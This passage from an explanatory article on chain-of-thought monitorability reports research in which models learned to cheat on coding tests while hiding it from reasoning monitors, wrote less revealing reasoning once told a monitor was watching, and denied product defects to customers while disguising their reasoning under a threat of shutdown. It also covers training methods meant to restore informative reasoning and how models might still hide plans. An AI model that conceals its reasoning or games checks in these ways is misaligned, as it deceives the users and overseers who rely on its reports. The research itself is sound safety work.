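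OpenAI advises against strong pressure on the reasoning of its most capable models and now scans its training runs for accidental grading. After Astra, it also promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

These are the companies' own rules, and the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* only recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Redwood Research would like outsiders to review the evidence more often. It also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because training on older models' outputs and spillover from graded answers may well do more damage.

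### Whether monitoring caused the decline

The accidental grading probably doesn't explain most of the decline. OpenAI's checks on the GPT-5.4 models make a large effect unlikely, and the sharpest fall came in a later model, for which OpenAI is fairly confident there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. Nobody has published a comparison of Anthropic's models with versions trained without the error. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of training. But it attributes this mainly to spillover, in which grading the answers also changes the reasoning, because the two aren't strongly separated in Anthropic's models. Developers would grade answers even if nobody read the reasoning.

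Growing capability explains more of the evidence. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has less need to write it out, whether or not anyone monitors it. Shorter reasoning accounts for most of Astra's lower score.

Monitoring does have an effect of its own, however, which OpenAI found by running the experiment missing from the studies of CVs. It instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, added a message saying that a monitor would read its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack in the runs without the message. Adding the message, with the task otherwise the same, caused Astra to write much less and the monitor to catch substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

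The message also said what the monitor could not see, which Astra may have taken as a hint. The effect also wasn't general. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge, mentioning a monitor made little difference to how often a monitor caught it.

The attack experiment can't explain the decline in the standard tests, where Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's even though OpenAI did nothing to make Astra evade a monitor. Monitoring could have caused that decline only if Astra already assumed somebody would read what it wrote. OpenAI could check for this assumption by telling Astra, in half of the runs, that nobody will read it.

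## Training that rewards informative reasoning

The penalised coding agents learned to hide their cheating because harmless-looking reasoning earned a higher score. A developer could instead reward reasoning for showing what the model is about to do. In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues tested this approach in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Their reward does not depend on whether the model cheats or on a monitor's verdict, so the model earns no extra reward for making its reasoning look harmless.

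### A reward for predicting the output

The reward measures how much a chain of thought helps predict the model's output, compared with knowing only the prompt. The equivalent in jury selection would be to score a prosecutor's reasons by how well they predict which jurors he strikes, not by how acceptable they sound to the judge.

The quantity is called mutual information. Suppose a coding model writes either a plan to cheat or ordinary-looking reasoning, then produces either cheating or honest code. Each row below describes 100 attempts by a different imaginary model.

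| Model | Plan, then cheats | Plan, then honest | Ordinary, then cheats | Ordinary, then honest | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 bits |
| Mostly matched | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.28 bits |
| Exactly matched | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Exactly reversed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always hides cheating | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 bits |

In the second row, somebody who hasn't read the reasoning would put the chance of cheating at 50%. Reading it moves that to 80% or 20%. The reader gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, in the 80% of cases where the output matches the reasoning, and loses 1.32 bits in the other 20%. The average gain is

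0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits.

The reversed model also scores a full bit, although anyone who took its reasoning literally would be wrong every time. Mutual information measures only whether the output can be predicted from the text, not whether the text means what it appears to mean.

In training, the model attempts each prompt x several times, producing chains of thought z₁ to zₙ and outputs o₁ to oₙ. The reward for attempt i is

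rᵢ = [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))] ÷ length of oᵢ.

The first term is high if the output was likely given its own chain of thought. The second subtracts how likely the same output was, on average, across all the chains of thought for that prompt.

Anwar and colleagues made two additions. They cut every reward above the 75th percentile to that level, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They also limited how far training could change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. The full objective is to

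maximise the average of r over the least informative 75% of attempts, while keeping D ≤ ε,

where D is the average, over chains of thought, of

Σ (new probability of an output − old probability)² ÷ old probability.

If the original model cheats 90% of the time after a certain chain of thought, then with ε at 0.4 and only two possible outputs, training could lower that rate to about 71% but no further. The limit therefore makes it harder to give familiar text a new, private meaning, as the reversed model does, but the model can still write different reasoning.

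### Repairing a model that hid its cheating

For the first test, Anwar and colleagues trained three small models against a monitor, which taught the models to cheat on Python problems and hide it. They chose the model that cheated most and trained it using only the new objective and a reward for correct formatting. They then tested it on 192 new problems, with four attempts at each.

| Model | Cheating | Genuine successes | Cheating caught | False alarms |
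|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The model cheated least without the limit, but mainly because about 69% of its programs failed even the tests it could see, compared with about 25% with the limit. The monitor was also less reliable without the limit. Across all runs, only 23% of the attempts it flagged were really cheating, compared with 77% with the limit.

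However, undetected cheating made up 17% of attempts with the limit and 5% without it, so a developer who cared only about this measure might prefer the version without the limit. Even with the limit, the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained. Looser limits raised the catch rate to 40–55%, but they also raised false alarms to 12–15% and made results vary more from run to run.

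### Revealing a plan or replacing it

Reasoning can become more informative in two ways. A model might go on cheating but write down its plan, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it might stop cheating and write ordinary reasoning that leads to honest code, which they call replacement. The objective favours neither, and which one happens depends on what the original model can already do, because training can't easily reinforce open plans to cheat if the model almost never writes them.

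To find out which had happened, they gave the original model the repaired model's reasoning and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% from the same reasoning. The original model could therefore already write correct code, and the repair worked mostly by replacing the reasoning that came before it.

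Training must also have made some hidden cheating visible. The monitor caught cheating in about 1% of the original model's attempts and about 10% of the repaired model's. If training had only removed hidden cheating, that share would not have grown.

### A model that denied product defects

The second test began with a model that had learned to conceal its reasoning without any penalty. Haskins and colleagues, who devised the set-up earlier in 2026, trained a model on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from a company's customers. Further documents described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. None of the documents showed disguised reasoning, yet the model's reasoning became less revealing while it continued to deny defects.

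Anwar and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In one example, an internal report confirmed that a product's firmware could leak the names of customers' Wi-Fi networks. The model reasoned that only public advisories counted, found none, and told the customer that no such problem was known. The model could cite the missing advisory as an acceptable reason, much as a prosecutor can cite a race-neutral one.

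This is some evidence that knowing about inspection can be enough to cause concealment, as happened when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning. But the effect may be fragile. When Anwar and colleagues tried the same documents on two other models, one learned to deny defects but not to disguise its reasoning, and the other didn't learn to deny them.

Training with the limit reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the attempts where a defect existed, and raised honest disclosures from 17.3% to 74.6%. The share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. When trained without the limit, the model stopped denying defects altogether, so here the limit reduced the improvement.

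The catch rate could have risen almost entirely because honest answers replaced hidden denials, rather than because hidden denials became visible. After the repair, denials that the monitor caught barely changed, going from about 22% to 23% of attempts, while denials that it missed fell from about 34% to 2%. Anwar and colleagues found a similar rise in the catch rate among customer questions that had drawn a denial both before and after training. This rules out a change in which questions drew denials as the explanation, but honest answers may still have replaced hidden denials within each question.

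### Restoring reasoning that had become too short

Developers have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair a model's reasoning after training it to be brief. Another language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On difficult science questions, 200 steps of training for brevity lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair raised it to 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

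That sounds like a good bargain until one compares the repaired model with the same model after only 100 steps of shortening.

| Questions | Shortened for 100 steps: length | Score | Shortened for 200 steps, then repaired: length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 367 tokens | 3.62 | 384 tokens | 3.66 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1,583 tokens | 3.73 | 1,637 tokens | 3.69 |
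| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 115 tokens | 3.91 | 119 tokens | 3.91 |

When their reasoning was nearly the same length, the two models scored about the same. A developer could apparently have got most of the benefit by stopping the shortening halfway. This fits the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

The scores also depend on a language model's judgment. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in software. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the graded models, the jury's grades matched a human's 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across three models, the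 jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. Grading a security analysis is a different task from rating how complete a chain of thought is, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on small differences in a model's ratings. The Python results are more reliable because tests established which programs cheated.

There is better evidence that the training can help models that nobody has damaged first. Anwar and colleagues asked a monitor to read part of a model's reasoning and predict whether its response would be unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the monitor's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2% after the model's training, with safe and unsafe responses weighted equally. The model also gave fewer unsafe responses. On two other sets of requests, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points.

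### Rewarding the monitor for being right

A more obvious method is to reward the model when a monitor reading its reasoning reaches the right verdict. According to Anwar and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found only limited and inconsistent gains from this. One possible reason is that a reward based only on whether the verdict was right carries little information about how the model should change its reasoning.

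Anwar and colleagues had more success in their earlier study of Python, mathematics and Lean tasks. They kept the rewards that had taught other models to hide cheating, but added 1 point when the monitor's verdict was right and subtracted 1 when it was wrong. The mutual-information reward, added to the same rewards, made the monitor about as accurate on the Python and mathematics tasks without using any information about which attempts involved cheating. The Python model stopped cheating during training, and the mathematics model never cheated. In Lean, cheating became less common but continued.

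Rewarding correct verdicts requires the developer to know whether the model misbehaved in each training attempt. It can't directly cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to label, which are a large part of the reason for reading a model's reasoning. A reward based on mutual information, by contrast, may favour detail that has nothing to do with misbehaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and returns to rewards based on a monitor.

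Fu and colleagues added a possible influence to each prompt, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. The model earned 4 points if it did what the addition encouraged and its reasoning openly cited the addition as a cause. It lost 2 points if only one of these was true and scored 0 if neither was. They also tried two methods in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had extra guidance on explaining such influences.

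Monitorability scores rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, but by very different amounts. With the points system and one of the monitors, Mistral Small's score went from 46 to 76 out of 100, while Qwen3.5-9B's went from 73.5 to 74.3. The reward also gives 4 points to a model that deceives somebody and admits it in its reasoning, but none to a model that stays honest. This encourages models to admit deception rather than avoid it, so a developer would not want to use the reward unchanged on a model meant for the public.

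Fu and colleagues also showed that the usual score can exaggerate what a monitor catches. Suppose a hint raises the share of answers that match it from 40% to 60%. Out of 100 answers given with the hint, 60 match it, but the hint may have caused only 20 of those. A monitor that flags 18 of the 60 could have caught 90% of those 20 answers or none of them, depending on which ones it flagged. The method in *Monitoring Monitorability* reports the upper bound, 90%. When Fu and colleagues recalculated their results using the lower bound, 26 of the 27 scores still rose, so their gains don't depend on assuming that the flagged answers were ones the hint caused.

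### Gains from ordinary training

Reasoning sometimes becomes easier to monitor even when developers reward only correct, properly formatted answers. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models this way on mathematics, code, science and tasks that check whether a response follows precise instructions. They measured monitorability on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly with planted hints like those in OpenAI's tests of Astra.

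Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 training steps. It averaged 0.17 for models trained on following instructions but only 0.06 for those trained on science. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. One model that trained on science became harder to monitor on code. Monitorability did not reliably rise with ability, so developers can't count on it increasing as models improve.

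Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. As scores rose, the models' responses became less varied, and both their reasoning and their answers drew more on the prompt, while the answers tended to draw less on the reasoning. This raises a doubt about the gains, because a model that draws more on the prompt may mention a planted hint more often even if its answer depends little on its reasoning.

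They checked this by changing the conclusion of a chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the hint tests for one model. For the other, they agreed in mathematics but less consistently elsewhere. So some of the free improvement is probably real, but hint tests alone may overstate it.

### What a model could still hide

The mutual-information reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret counts as informative, as the reversed model in the first table illustrates. Anwar and colleagues saw this problem in their earlier study, before they devised the limit, when they added the reward to their equations experiment with the smaller model. In one of five runs, the model stopped misleading the monitor and solved nearly all the equations in plain steps. In three, it partly misled the monitor, sometimes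 by writing mistakes that it then ignored. In the last, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow and earned the highest information score, although it could no longer solve the equations.

A model could also raise its score by repeating its answer in its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, the share of its chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The information score rose only slightly, because repeating an answer adds little to it when the model's other attempts reach the same answer.

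The limit in the later study discourages private codes, but Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee against selective concealment. A model might learn to write revealing reasoning in general and still be able to hide a particular plan. To test whether the repair gave the shortened model more control over its reasoning, they told the model to follow rules like those OpenAI used with Astra. After adjusting for length, it obeyed about 6% of the time before the repair and 6% to 7% afterwards. This is reassuring for this model, which had little control to begin with, but it is weaker evidence about a model like Astra, which followed such instructions in most attempts.

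The models that Anwar and colleagues repaired had all learned to reason uninformatively in experiments designed to cause this. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a leading model whose reasoning became uninformative during normal development. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or new pressure to evade a monitor, both of which a released model would probably face.
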